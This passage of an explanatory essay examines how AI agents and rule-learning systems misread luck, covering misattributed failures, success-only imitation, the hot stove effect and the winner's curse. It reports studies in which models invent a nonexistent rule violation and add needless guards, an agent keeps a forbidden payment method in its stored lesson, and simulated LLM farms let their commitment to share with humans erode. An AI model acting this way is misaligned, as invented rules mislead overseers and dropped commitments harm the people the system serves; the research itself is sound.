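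*Memory as Belief* (2026) uses more careful instructions. The model is given several attempts at the same problem, and if all of them failed, it may write only a pitfall or a check, not a positive answer. This would rule out "use Zanric" after a string of bad luck, though it would still allow "avoid Ellery". Including several attempts also helps because, if Ellery failed in some and succeeded in others, there is less reason to blame the choice of Ellery.

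Models often misidentify the cause of a failure even when there is a real fault to find. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents learn only from failed runs, on tasks that each model had already failed three times, and checked by hand what the agents had stored. With ReasoningBank and the model Qwen3.5-27B, 46.5% of the updates from household tasks and 53.2% of those from customer-service tasks left out the relevant cause or gave an unrelated or unsupported one.

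About three in ten of the updates also lost their conditions or were worded with more certainty than the evidence supported. For instance, advice to go back before starting a new search became advice to always go back from a results page. This resembles the mistake in the backup example, except that here the writer, not the reader, dropped the condition.

The agents in this study had a harder task than Nakayashiki's, because they did not receive the official verdict on their runs. But if a model misidentifies a real cause about half the time, we should not expect it to recognise reliably when the agent's choices did not cause the result.

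*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that tries to pay for a change to a reservation with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the payment fails, the agent concludes that it took its steps in the wrong order, and it stores advice to reorder them and try again. The stored lesson therefore still recommends the forbidden payment. The failure resulted from a real mistake, so the agent should have changed its behaviour, but it changed the order of its steps instead of the payment method.

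### Repairs for failures that never happened

In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the failure. They gave models records of a simple board game and asked them to improve the software around the game-playing agent. The models could add any of four guards, which check the agent's moves or its view of the board. One guard blocked moves that broke an unspecified "special rule".

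The only violation of this kind in the researchers' set-up was an illegal castling move. The program that generated the games could not produce one, so the researchers inserted it by hand when they wanted a real violation. Otherwise every move was legal and was labelled as legal, and a program confirmed there was nothing to fix.

The instructions nevertheless presented the records as "failing games" and told the model to choose guards that would remove the failures. They also told it to leave out unnecessary guards and allowed it to choose none. Five models each did 12 runs per condition.

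| Games and instructions | Runs that added the special-rule guard |
|---|---|
| Games with a real violation | 60 of 60 |
| Legal games with no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| Legal games in which some squares happened to repeat | 15 of 60 |
| The same games, with a note that the rules were complete | 0 of 60 |
| The same games, with instructions that did not mention failures | 0 of 60 |

In a quarter of the runs with repeated squares, the models invented a violation. One of them, GLM-5.1, wrote that the agent had broken "the special rule that a cell cannot be played twice". The game had no such rule, and every move GLM-5.1 cited was labeled "legal".

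The models added the guard only under three conditions. The first was a pattern that resembled a familiar rule. When the researchers planted repeated squares, 13 of 60 runs added the guard, but none of 180 runs did so when the planted moves shared a column, lay along a diagonal or were in the corners. Many board games have rules about occupied squares or repeated positions, and the models seem to have carried these over. The other two conditions were that the list of rules might be incomplete and that the instruction presupposed failures. When any one of the three was removed, no run added the guard.

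The comparison of instructions is the most useful for understanding lessons. The researchers showed the models the same games and changed only the wording of the instructions, so the presupposition must have contributed to the invented failures. The two-tool experiment has no equally clean comparison. But a chance failure is a real event, and a model that looks for its cause has more to work with than one that reads only legal games.

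The rates also depend heavily on the model. GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 invented violations, and two of the five models produced none. Three models added later produced 2 more in 36 runs. A count of 0 in 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, so the changes in wording may have made the error rare without eliminating it. The invented guard never blocked a legal move, so it did not harm play, but it added a useless part to the software.

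Wang and colleagues then ran the models in a loop, which is closer to how a rule-learning system works. In each of four rounds, a model proposed guards, and a judging program either rejected them or added them permanently. The instructions no longer mentioned failing games, and the prompt showed that the current software already had a perfect score.

When the program accepted any guard that did not lower the score, the useless guard was present in 1 of 60 trials after the first round and 11 of 60 after the fourth. The researchers attribute this to the task, since a model whose job is to keep adding guards may look for something to add. If the guard continued to appear at the same average rate, roughly 5% a round, about 40% of systems would have it after ten rounds. The true figure would probably be lower, because two of the five models accounted for ten of the eleven cases and the others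 might never add it.

A stricter program accepted only proposals that raised the score. On games that included some real failures, the useless guard still got through in 2 of 60 trials, because the model had proposed it together with guards that worked. When the model had to cite, for each guard, a game with a confirmed failure that the guard would have removed, the useless guard got through in none of the 60 trials and the two useful guards got through in all 60.

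That last requirement helps guard against invented failures, but it would not prevent the rule against Ellery. Ellery's error really happened, so a model could cite it, and calling Zanric might have avoided it that night. A check on lessons from chance failures would also have to require evidence that the original choice was wrong.

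## Learning only from successes and abandoning what failed

A rule-learning system can judge every result correctly and still write a bad rule if the results it sees are a misleading selection. This happens when it studies only its successes, or when it abandons an option after bad luck and so gets no further results to correct the mistake.

### Copying the runs that succeeded

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act from rewards. Some methods train a model to imitate the actions that usually preceded each level of reward in past runs, and a user then asks it for a high reward. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) showed in *You Can't Count on Luck* that these methods can fail badly when the reward depends partly on chance.

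In one example, an agent has tried three actions equally often. A safe action always earns 1. A gamble earns 1 half the time, but its losses are so large that it averages −2.5. A second gamble never earns exactly 1, so we can ignore it here.

Suppose the records cover 300 runs, 100 of each action. All 100 safe runs earned 1, and so did 50 runs of the first gamble. If a user asks the model for a reward of 1, it will take the gamble a third of the time and earn an average of

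(1/3 × −2.5) + (2/3 × 1) = −0.17

The safe action would have earned 1 every time. The model goes wrong because the runs it copies exclude the other 50 runs of the gamble, which lost 6 on average. More data would not help, because even in three million runs, a third of the runs that earned 1 would still be gambles.

Paster and colleagues proved when this kind of copying works. Let s₀ be the situation at the start of a run, a₀ the first action, s_t the situation after t actions, and I(τ) the recorded result of run τ. A model that exactly copies the actions from runs with result z will reliably achieve z if and only if, at every step,

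p(s_t | s₀, a₀, …, a_{t−1}) = p(s_t | s₀, a₀, …, a_{t−1}, I(τ) = z)

The left side is the probability that the world responds in a certain way to what the agent has done so far. The right side is the same probability among only the runs that ended in z. If the two are equal, the selected runs were no luckier than the rest. They differ for the gamble, which wins 50% of the time overall but 100% of the time among runs that earned 1.

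The proof in one direction is short. If the two sides match, the model's own runs will follow the same pattern as the runs it copied, which all ended in z. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that considers the whole run so far. In an earlier draft, the model had to consider only the latest situation and action, but other researchers found a counterexample to that version.

When the same actions always bring the same response, both sides are equal and copying successes is safe. Most of the standard tests for these methods met this condition or nearly met it, which is why the problem had attracted little attention.

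### Judging a run by the average of similar runs

ESPER, the solution that Paster and colleagues propose, replaces each run's own result with the average result of similar runs. One part of the program sorts the runs into groups. Another part tries to predict how the world will respond to each action, and the sorting part learns to form groups that don't improve these predictions. This stops the program from separating lucky runs from unlucky ones. The groups must still help predict the agent's actions, or the program could put every run into one group.

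In the gambling example, each action could have its own group. The gamble's group would average −2.5 and the safe action's group would average 1, so a user who asked for an average of 1 would get the safe action every time.

The researchers compared ESPER with copying by result and with CQL, an established method that estimates the value of each action. The best possible average was 1 in all three tasks.

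| Task | Copying by result | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 (a number puzzle) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, players try to get four pieces in a row. The opponent played perfectly, except that it failed to defend the rightmost column 20% of the time. Half of the recorded games came from a player that put every piece in that column, so many of the winning games came from a bad strategy that happened to work. Paster and colleagues report the score for copying by result as 0.8 in their table but 0.2 in their text. ESPER scored higher than both. In the puzzle, 20 times as much data did not improve copying by result.

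ESPER needs a fairly good model of how the world responds, and its training can be unstable. Grouping is much easier for a system with a log like the one for the two export tools, Ellery and Zanric. If the system has kept the failed calls, it can group all the calls to Ellery and judge each one by the group's 84% success rate.

Agent Workflow Memory saves routines only from runs it classifies as successful, so it keeps no record of failures. If it had saved a routine from every successful export, it would have 202 for Ellery and 145 for Zanric, but no record of Zanric's 95 failures. The number of routines also depends on how often the system tried each tool. If it had called Zanric three times as often, Zanric would have about 435 successes and would look more than twice as well supported as Ellery.

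### Success filters in training language models

Developers often train language models by sampling many attempts, keeping the successful ones and training the model to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, defends this practice to some extent. Russo proved that exact imitation of successes cannot lower a model's success rate. For a single choice, the improvement is

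relative gain in success rate = (standard deviation of the options' success rates ÷ their average)²

where each option counts in proportion to how often the model already chooses it. The gain is small when the options are similar. In Russo's example, a model chooses equally often between options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and one round of imitation closes only 1% of the gap between its success rate and the best possible one.

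The gain would also be modest for the export tools. A system that called them equally often would succeed in 72.3% of runs. If it then copied its successful runs, it would call Ellery in 58% of runs and succeed in 74.2%, compared with 84.2% if it always called Ellery. It would have to repeat the process nine times, with plenty of new runs each time, before it called Ellery in 95% of runs.

Russo's proof is consistent with the gambling example. Copying raises the share of runs that earn 1 from 50% to 83%, but the average reward is still negative because the label "earned 1" does not reflect the size of the losses. Russo warns that turning a graded reward into a pass mark can lead a model away from its real objective. An AI advisor could make this mistake if it counted an investment tip as a success whenever the customer made any profit.

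Russo points out that luck is also less of a problem when a model is only writing text, because each new word is added to the previous ones. The only randomness comes from the model's sampling, until the model calls remote servers or deals with people.

The guarantee also does not cover small samples. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that compares the actions an agent took from the same situation. In the paper's illustration, the agent tried action A seven times and succeeded six times, then tried action B once and succeeded. The method can reward B too strongly because B's perfect record is based on one attempt. Situations with this kind of uneven evidence rose from 9% to 28% of the total during training, because as a model improves, it mostly repeats certain actions and tries the others only occasionally.

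Li and colleagues correct for this by moving each action's average towards the average for the situation:

adjusted average = (n × action's average + κ × situation's average) / (n + κ)

Here n is the number of attempts and κ sets the strength of the correction. If κ is 4, B's average falls from 1 to 0.90 and A's rises from 0.857 to 0.864. B is still ahead, so the researchers add a second correction based on how much of the variation in results lies between the actions. In this example only about 2% does, so B's one success has almost no effect on training.

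With a small model, the two corrections raised the success rate by 5.2 percentage points on simulated household tasks and 7.3 points on online shopping. With a larger model, the gains were 1.1 and 2.3 points.

Another approach is to repeat the attempt. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) returns an agent to the same situation, lets it continue several times after each candidate action, and scores the action by the share of continuations that succeed. This is much better evidence of decision quality than one result, but it requires a way to restore the situation. An action that succeeded only once can also still enter the training data if no other action did better.

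Researchers can also select runs by how the agent behaved. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compares this with selecting by result, using agents that train other models. Agents that learned from runs selected for good behaviour scored 30.7 overall, compared with 26.1 for runs selected by result. But selecting by result brought an improvement in eight of the 12 settings and selecting by behaviour in seven, so the advantage is not clear-cut. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) makes a case for learning from some failed runs too, because they can still show a useful procedure, such as checking whether each command had the intended effect.

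Even when luck plays no part, a model that copies runs based on their results can do no better than the best run in its data, as *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) explains. It cannot combine the good start of one run with the good finish of another.

### The firms that are no longer there

People make the same mistake when they study successful companies. Jerker Denrell, who researches organisations, calls this the undersampling of failure. Krakovsky (2004) reports that he thought of it at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and good at winning support for ideas that others doubted. Denrell realised that someone would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly, since a bad idea loses the most money when its founder persists and persuades others to invest.

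Missing failures inflate the apparent returns of risky strategies most. Imagine 100 cautious firms that each make a profit of 5, and 100 risky firms of which half make 20 and half lose 20. The risky firms make nothing on average. If the losers close, an observer will see only the 100 cautious firms making 5 and the 50 risky ones making 20, and may conclude that risk quadruples profits.

Denrell's point applies to any library of successful runs, including published success stories that a person collects for an AI advisor. Statistical methods could correct for missing data if that were the only problem, but Denrell argues that people also describe the same behaviour differently depending on how it turned out, calling it visionary after a success and reckless after a failure.

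A rule-learning system therefore needs a record of its failures, but it does not have to write a lesson from each one. In Nakayashiki's experiment, lessons from chance failures did more harm than lessons from lucky successes. A simple count of failures would supply the missing information without requiring a model to explain them.

### The hot stove effect

A system that repeats what worked also determines which results it will see next. Denrell and March (2001) studied one consequence, the hot stove effect, in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a stove again, even a cold one.

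A learner keeps choosing an option it overrates, so later results bring the estimate down, but it avoids an option it underrates, so that estimate stays too low.

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) analyses a simple case. A learner tries two options once each, then tries whichever did better, choosing the first option if they tied. Suppose a system that keeps no log does this with Ellery, which works 84% of the time, and Zanric, which works 60%.

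| First call to Ellery | First call to Zanric | Chance of this start | Third call | Ellery's expected average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Either result | 84% | Ellery | 92% |
| Fails | Fails | 6.4% | Ellery | 42% |
| Fails | Works | 9.6% | Zanric | 0% |

The figures in the last column, weighted by their probabilities, average 80%, four points below Ellery's true success rate. The whole error comes from the last row. If the system had given Ellery another call there too, the expected average in that row would have been 42%, and the overall average would have been 84%.

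The last row is more serious over a longer period. Ellery has failed in its only run, and Zanric has worked in its only run. If the system always calls the tool with the higher average, it will never call Ellery again, because Zanric's average cannot fall to zero after a success. Almost one in ten systems would use the worse tool permanently and have 24 extra failures per hundred runs. Some of the others could also settle permanently on the worse tool later.

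A long log protects against this, since one more failure hardly changes an average based on 240 runs. The danger is greatest with new tools, rare tasks and systems that store lessons without recording how many runs each is based on.

A learner can form biased beliefs even if it only tries an option less often after poor results, without abandoning it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average payoff so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The option's payoffs vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is below zero in 58.7% of cases.

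The bias arises because later results dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the true average payoff is 0, an option whose first two payoffs average 1 has an expected average of 1/6 after ten more tries, whereas one whose first two average −1 has an expected average of −2/3 after one more. The bias is larger when payoffs vary more and fades as the learner collects more results.

Even perfect use of Bayes' rule does not fully remove the effect. Denrell shows that these learners' beliefs are right on average. But if they collect more results after a good start, and payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed, more than half end up with an estimate below the prior average, balanced by a smaller number with higher estimates. Most of a company's AI advisors could therefore be too pessimistic about the same new supplier, even if each had reasoned correctly from its own results.

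An adaptive system's results can look too good as well as too bad. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that stopping when an option's results look good, or reporting the option because it did well, pushes its average upwards. An abandoned option can look worse than it is while the chosen one looks better. The same thing happens when a system picks the best-scoring of many rules.

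### How people and language models react to recent results

The evidence for the hot stove effect in people is mixed. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) had 42 students choose between two unmarked buttons 400 times. One button always gave 3 points. The other gave 4 points 80% of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 3.2. The students saw only the points from the button they pressed.

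Students in Fujikawa's experiment chose the better button 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs. Three students pressed it exactly once in 400 choices, and two never pressed it. This looks like the hot stove effect, but Fujikawa did not run a version that showed both payoffs, which would have tested this more directly. The difference between the two experiments suggests that the strength of the effect depends on the participants or the set-up.

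Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave similar tasks to two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and to 110 people. Each model and person chose between two options 100 times. In one task, option A always paid 0, while option B had a 90% chance of paying 1 and a 10% chance of losing 10, so B was slightly worse on average.

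Across four tasks, the models picked the option that had the higher payoff in the previous round 78% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and how it received the history. People did so 67% of the time. After option B lost 10, the models mostly avoided it for one round and then returned to it. They did this even when every prompt listed all the earlier payoffs, so they could have calculated the averages.

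This experiment does not test the hot stove effect, because it showed the models the payoffs of both options in every round. A model that had avoided B could still see a payoff of 1 from B and return to it. If the model had seen only the payoffs of its own choices, its last observed payoff for B would have remained −10, and the same habit could have kept it from ever choosing B again.

Both models are old, but the 11 current models in Nakayashiki's study almost never changed tools after a chance failure when they had the success counts and an irrelevant note. Current models may react less to the latest result than older models did, or counts may be easier to use than a long list of payoffs.

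Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, found that four older models sometimes preferred an option that usually beat its partner, even when the alternative earned more on average. When the prompt also stated which option had paid more in each round, the models chose correctly more often among pairs they had already seen (82%, up from 75%) but less often across all possible pairs (73%, down from 77%). "Zanric beat Ellery" is the same kind of comparison, so a lesson containing it could be misleading once a third tool became available.

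### Exploration and its cost

The usual reply is that a system should keep exploring by sometimes trying options that look worse. Suppose a system has wrongly settled on Zanric and calls Ellery on one night in 20. It would need about 20 calls to Ellery, and so 400 nights, to detect the difference at the same 5% significance and 80% power as before. If the system had correctly settled on Ellery, testing Zanric at the same rate would cause 1.2 extra failures per hundred runs.

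The system can reduce this loss by exploring mostly where it has little evidence. Nie and colleagues simulated a method that rates options more favorably when they have few results. Its estimate for the best option soon became accurate, whereas the estimate stayed too low when the learner always chose the option with the highest average.

Denrell and March also found that the bias against new and risky options shrinks when learners adapt more slowly or remember less reliably. By this reasoning, ReasoningBank could preserve a lesson drawn from bad luck, because it keeps every lesson. Reflexion would soon drop such a lesson, since it keeps only the last few reflections. But Denrell and March point out that slower adaptation and less reliable memory also make learners more likely to persist with poor options.

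A language model should not be relied on to make random choices about when to explore. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Over 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one server 70% of the time and two others less than 1% of the time combined. A model told to test a neglected tool occasionally might hardly ever do so. Ordinary software can draw the random number instead, and Gu and colleagues found that strong models can follow a random number they are given.

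The harder objection to exploration is that it can harm people. A failed export means some extra work, but an AI advisor that explores is trying out treatments or loans on people. Suppose two operations appear to have death rates of 8% and 16%, and the advisor recommends the first to 95% of patients and the second to the rest. By the same statistical standard, about 170 patients would need to have the second operation to show reliably whether it is worse. If it is, about 14 of them would die who would have survived the first. If the true rates are the other way round, a rule against the second operation would cause eight extra deaths per hundred patients for as long as it lasted.

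Researchers running clinical trials face the same choice, but they ask for consent and stop if the harm becomes clear. An advisor that quietly varies its recommendations does neither. Where possible, a system should get the missing results without putting anyone at risk. For example, the export system could run Ellery on a copy of the file, and an advisor could follow what happens to people who choose the other option for their own reasons. Those people may differ from the advisor's usual customers, so their results would be weaker evidence than a trial's. But the results would at least show whether the rejected option was still failing.

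## Choosing the rules that scored best

Some rule-learning systems write many candidate rules, test them all and keep the one with the highest score. That score tends to be too high, because luck helped the rule come first and won't carry over to later use. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it can happen even though the system counts failures as well as successes. The name comes from auctions. Similarly, the firm that wins a contract by offering the lowest price is often the one that most underestimated the cost.

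### How far the best score overshoots

Suppose a system writes 30 sets of rules for the nightly export, and the export succeeds 84% of the time under each. If the system tries each set on ten exports, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one set scores ten out of ten. The system would adopt that set as flawless, but about 16 of the next hundred exports would fail.

When scores are averages over several runs and the candidates are equally good, the expected overshoot is

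overshoot = cₙ × σ / √K

where n is the number of candidates, K is the number of runs per candidate and σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score. The factor cₙ is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives it from the fact that the highest draw is below v only if all n draws are. If F(v) is the chance that one draw is below v, and f(v) is the height of the curve there, then

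cₙ = ∫ v × n × F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ × f(v) dv

For 30 candidates, cₙ is about 2.04. With two runs each and σ = 0.05, the overshoot is 2.04 × 0.05 / 1.41, or about 0.07. If every candidate's long-run average were 0.50, the highest score would be about 0.57.

| Equally good candidates | cₙ | Overshoot with 2 runs each | Overshoot with 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.054 | 0.024 |
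| 30 | 2.04 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.089 | 0.040 |

Halving the overshoot takes four times as many runs. A chart of the best score so far can mislead, because the line would climb by about 0.07 over 30 candidates even if none was better than the first (see the column for two runs).

Candidates don't have to be equally good for this to happen. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) proved that the overshoot is never negative on average if each score is unbiased. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best candidate, and its true value is no higher than that candidate's. The winner's score therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best candidate's score exceeds its own, and that second difference is zero on average.

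The overshoot shrinks as the candidates become easier to tell apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. They simulated three candidates with equally spaced true values and a standard deviation of 1 in the scores, and corrected their figures in 2007 after a reader found an error.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of picking the best option | Overshoot as first printed | Corrected overshoot |
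|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The overshoot is also smaller when all candidates share the same errors. If every rule set faces the same tasks, an unusually hard task lowers all the scores and gives no candidate an advantage.

Picking the highest-scoring option can still be the right choice, but *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains that the estimate of the chosen option's value is too optimistic. That matters when a developer is deciding whether the new rules beat the old ones by enough to justify switching.

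A lucky score can also make the system reject better rules during the search. Suppose the current best set has a true value of 0.50 but a recorded score of 0.57, and the system writes a new set with a true value of 0.53. On two runs, the new set has only a 13% chance of beating that score. If the system ran the old set again alongside the new one, the new set would score higher 73% of the time.

Poor testing seems to be common in research on self-improving agents. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) cites an audit of 41 papers in this field, which concluded that most fail two or more "evaluation traps".

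### Shrinking the winning score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat every score as a noisy measurement and use Bayes' rule to combine it with what one would have expected beforehand. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the result is

adjusted score = m + w × (score − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/K)

Here m is the average score of all the candidates, and τ is the standard deviation of their true values. The weight w is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences. For 30 equally good candidates, τ and w are both 0, so every adjusted score equals the average. If τ and σ are both 0.05 and each candidate has two runs, w is two-thirds, and a candidate that scored 0.50 when the average is 0.40 has an adjusted score of 0.467.

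This correction can change the ranking only when candidates have had different numbers of runs. A set that scored 0.48 over ten runs would have an adjusted score of 0.473 and rank ahead of the set that scored 0.50 over two.

A reader's comment on the post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. The first box is labelled 50, which is exact. The other nine labels can be wrong by up to 19 coins in either direction, and the highest is 60. Each of those nine boxes contains 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets five fewer coins than the first box holds.

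Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian remedy requires somebody to supply the prior probabilities. A system with many candidates can estimate τ from the scores by subtracting the variance that noise alone would produce. But this assumes that the candidates come from a single group, which is doubtful when the system writes later rules by improving on earlier ones. The method may tolerate some error of this kind. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) tested a version of it in simulations and on real evaluations at Meta. It reduced bias more than existing methods, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

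### Evolved constitutions in a grid world

Kumar and colleagues searched for a constitution for six AI agents on a six-by-six grid. One team of three needs 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other needs 120 of stone and 30 gems to build a market. The agents can gather, deposit, talk, steal and attack, and they see only the squares around them. Every ten turns an "Overseer" eliminates the agent that has deposited least, so at most two are left after 40 turns. The stability score for a run is

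S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

where P is the average share of the two projects completed, V is the share of agents still alive at the end and C measures conflict. Because at least four agents are eliminated, the highest possible score is 0.6.

The search began with a constitution that told agents to sabotage opponents and hoard resources. Over 30 iterations, a language model read existing constitutions with their scores and proposed improvements. The system scored each candidate on two runs. The best score rose from 0.104 after the first iteration to 0.254 after the 11th and 0.577 after the 23rd. The winning constitution had seven rules in order of priority, starting with "Deposit First".

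The researchers report that this constitution averaged 0.556 over ten runs, but they include the two runs from the search. According to their scoring code, 0.577 should be the average of those two runs, which would therefore add up to 1.154. The average of the eight fresh runs would then be

(10 × 0.556 − 1.154) / 8 = 0.551

A fall from 0.577 to 0.551 is small and in the direction that the winner's curse predicts. But the published figures are not quite consistent, because the highest of the ten runs is given as 0.570, and so no two of them could have averaged 0.577. Perhaps all ten runs were fresh, in which case the fresh average is 0.556.

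The winner was chosen from more candidates than the 30 iterations suggest. Kumar and colleagues estimate about 180 simulations per search, which would mean about 90 candidates at two runs each. The winner also came from the best of five searches. With 90 equally good candidates and a σ of 0.05, the expected overshoot would be about 0.09.

Subtracting all of that from 0.577 still leaves the evolved constitution with a score of about 0.49. A constitution that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote after reading the rules of the game averaged 0.332 over ten runs, and a human-designed one that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest averaged 0.249. Luck cannot explain a lead that large, so the evolved rules were better in this game.

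New runs in the same world can't show whether the rules depend on that world. The researchers list only one random seed, the number that fixes a simulation's random draws, so every run may have used the same map. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan's *Internal vs. External* provides a better test because it used ten seeds, which varied the location of resources. Agents given seven rules with the same names completed an average of 92% of their projects, compared with 62% for agents with no constitution. The games lasted 80 turns instead of 40, so this is not an exact repeat, but the rules evidently worked on more than one map.

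The paper's appendix describes each evolved constitution as the one with the highest average across the ten test seeds, so it may have been selected partly on its test scores. This would not change the conclusion, because the evolved constitution's scores varied so little that picking the best of ten equally good constitutions would add less than 0.01 to the average score.

### When the incentives change

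Niranjani and colleagues also evolved a constitution for a public goods game. In each round, every player receives ten tokens and chooses how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the players. A player who contributes nothing gains at the others' expense, but the group does best when everyone contributes everything. The search produced three rules: contribute all ten tokens, spend one token to punish anyone who gave less, and announce each round that you will contribute fully.

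The researchers compared these rules with having no constitution and with rules that the players proposed and voted on. They then lowered the multiplier without changing the evolved rules.

| Multiplier | No constitution | Rules the players voted on | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At a multiplier of 0.75, players who all contribute ten tokens get 7.5 back, so the evolved rules cost them a quarter of their income. They ended with about 14% less wealth than players who voted on their own rules. The evolved rules' score barely changes because it compares the players' wealth with what full contribution would earn at the same multiplier, and these players always contribute fully.

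This was a failure to transfer, not the winner's curse. The evolved rules scored 0.472 in the first comparison at the original multiplier and 0.470 when the researchers repeated it. If luck had inflated the first score, the second should have been clearly lower. The players followed the rules in every condition, but doing so stopped working well when the multiplier changed. Extra runs under the same conditions can expose a lucky score, but even a thousand more at the original multiplier would not have revealed this problem.

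The comparison is somewhat unfair to the search, which was never run with the new multiplier, while the voting players knew which game they were in. A new search at 0.75 would probably have found a rule against contributing. The result therefore counts against keeping old rules in a new situation, not against searching for rules. Niranjani and colleagues suggest evolving a first draft and letting the agents amend it as conditions change, but they have not tested this.

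### Whether a growing memory helps at all

A system that adds lessons one at a time may never compare whole sets of rules, but its developer still has to decide whether the memory is worth having. Ye and colleagues tested this for Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank on three sets of web-browsing tasks, with three runs of each. These were the average success rates with the tasks in their usual order:

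| Tasks | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| VisualWebArena | 54.9% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| SCUBA | 29.7% | 28.0% | 31.1% |

Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank had both reported larger gains on WebArena. The first raised an older model's success rate from 32.7% to 36.3%, and the second raised another's from 46.7% to 53.9%. The newer agent does better without any memory than either older model, so it may have less to learn from the lessons.

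ReasoningBank's small gain on WebArena became a 4.5-point loss when the tasks were shuffled. Agent Workflow Memory did no better, falling to 49.1% in the first of the two shuffled orders. As in the public goods game, changing the conditions reversed the result, although here only the order of the tasks changed.

The spread between runs was larger with memory in 17 of the 24 comparisons. If memory made no difference to the spread, a result of 17 or more would occur only about 3% of the time. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because both methods share the same no-memory runs and the 24 comparisons are not independent.

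One case shows how an early lucky success can make runs diverge. A map website sometimes failed to load, so the agent estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. Roads are rarely that direct, but the estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, and the agent stored the method as a lesson. The earlier in a run it stored the lesson, the more often it used the formula in later tasks.

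Ye and colleagues gave the model that writes the lessons more information: the scoring criteria, error messages from the websites and a clearer description of what the agent could do. This raised ReasoningBank's success rate from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. Together these gains recovered 31% of the loss, but the agent still did worse in both orders than with no memory.

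### Principles that the score leaves out

A rule set can pass every test and still lack something important if the score does not measure it. None of the seven rules that Kumar and colleagues' search produced mentions honesty. The stability score gave no credit for honesty, so the search did not select for it.

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) uses a simulation to study what happens to a principle when following it lowers measured success. In the simulation, 100 farms run by a language model grow barley or hops and trade with one another to make beer. Each farm decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In the simplest version, every farm starts with a constitution that requires it to give at least half its beer to humans.

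After each round, the simulation replaces 40 farms. The more a farm has invested, the more likely a new farm is to inherit its constitution. A farm that keeps all its beer therefore has an advantage, and when such farms are rare, their number grows by about 40% a round. Each farm also revises its constitution based on its results.

Over 100 rounds, the farms gave humans 14% of their beer. They gave 22% when the starting constitution also told them to refuse trade with partners that did not share, and 27% when the trading rules were stricter. But in the last 20 rounds, sharing averaged about 6% across these three versions. Many constitutions still mentioned humans, but the commitment had become weaker or conditional, or notes about seed yields had replaced it.

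A more flexible version, which relaxed its trading rules when sharing was already low, raised the overall figure to 33% and slowed the decline but did not stop it. Chassang chose high rates of replacement and revision to reduce the computing the simulation needed, so its results do not show how fast real systems would change. The same pressure could easily arise elsewhere. For example, if developers scored an AI advisor on sales, they would penalise any rule that told it to admit when a customer did not need the product.

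### Testing the winner again

The simplest remedy for the winner's curse is to test the winning rules on fresh runs and report only the scores from those runs. This takes little compute compared with the search. Ten fresh runs would add about 6% to Kumar and colleagues' search of 180. But the remedy works only if the tasks in the fresh runs play no part in choosing the rules. If a developer tests 20 winners on the same reserved tasks and keeps the best, the score of that winner will be too high again.

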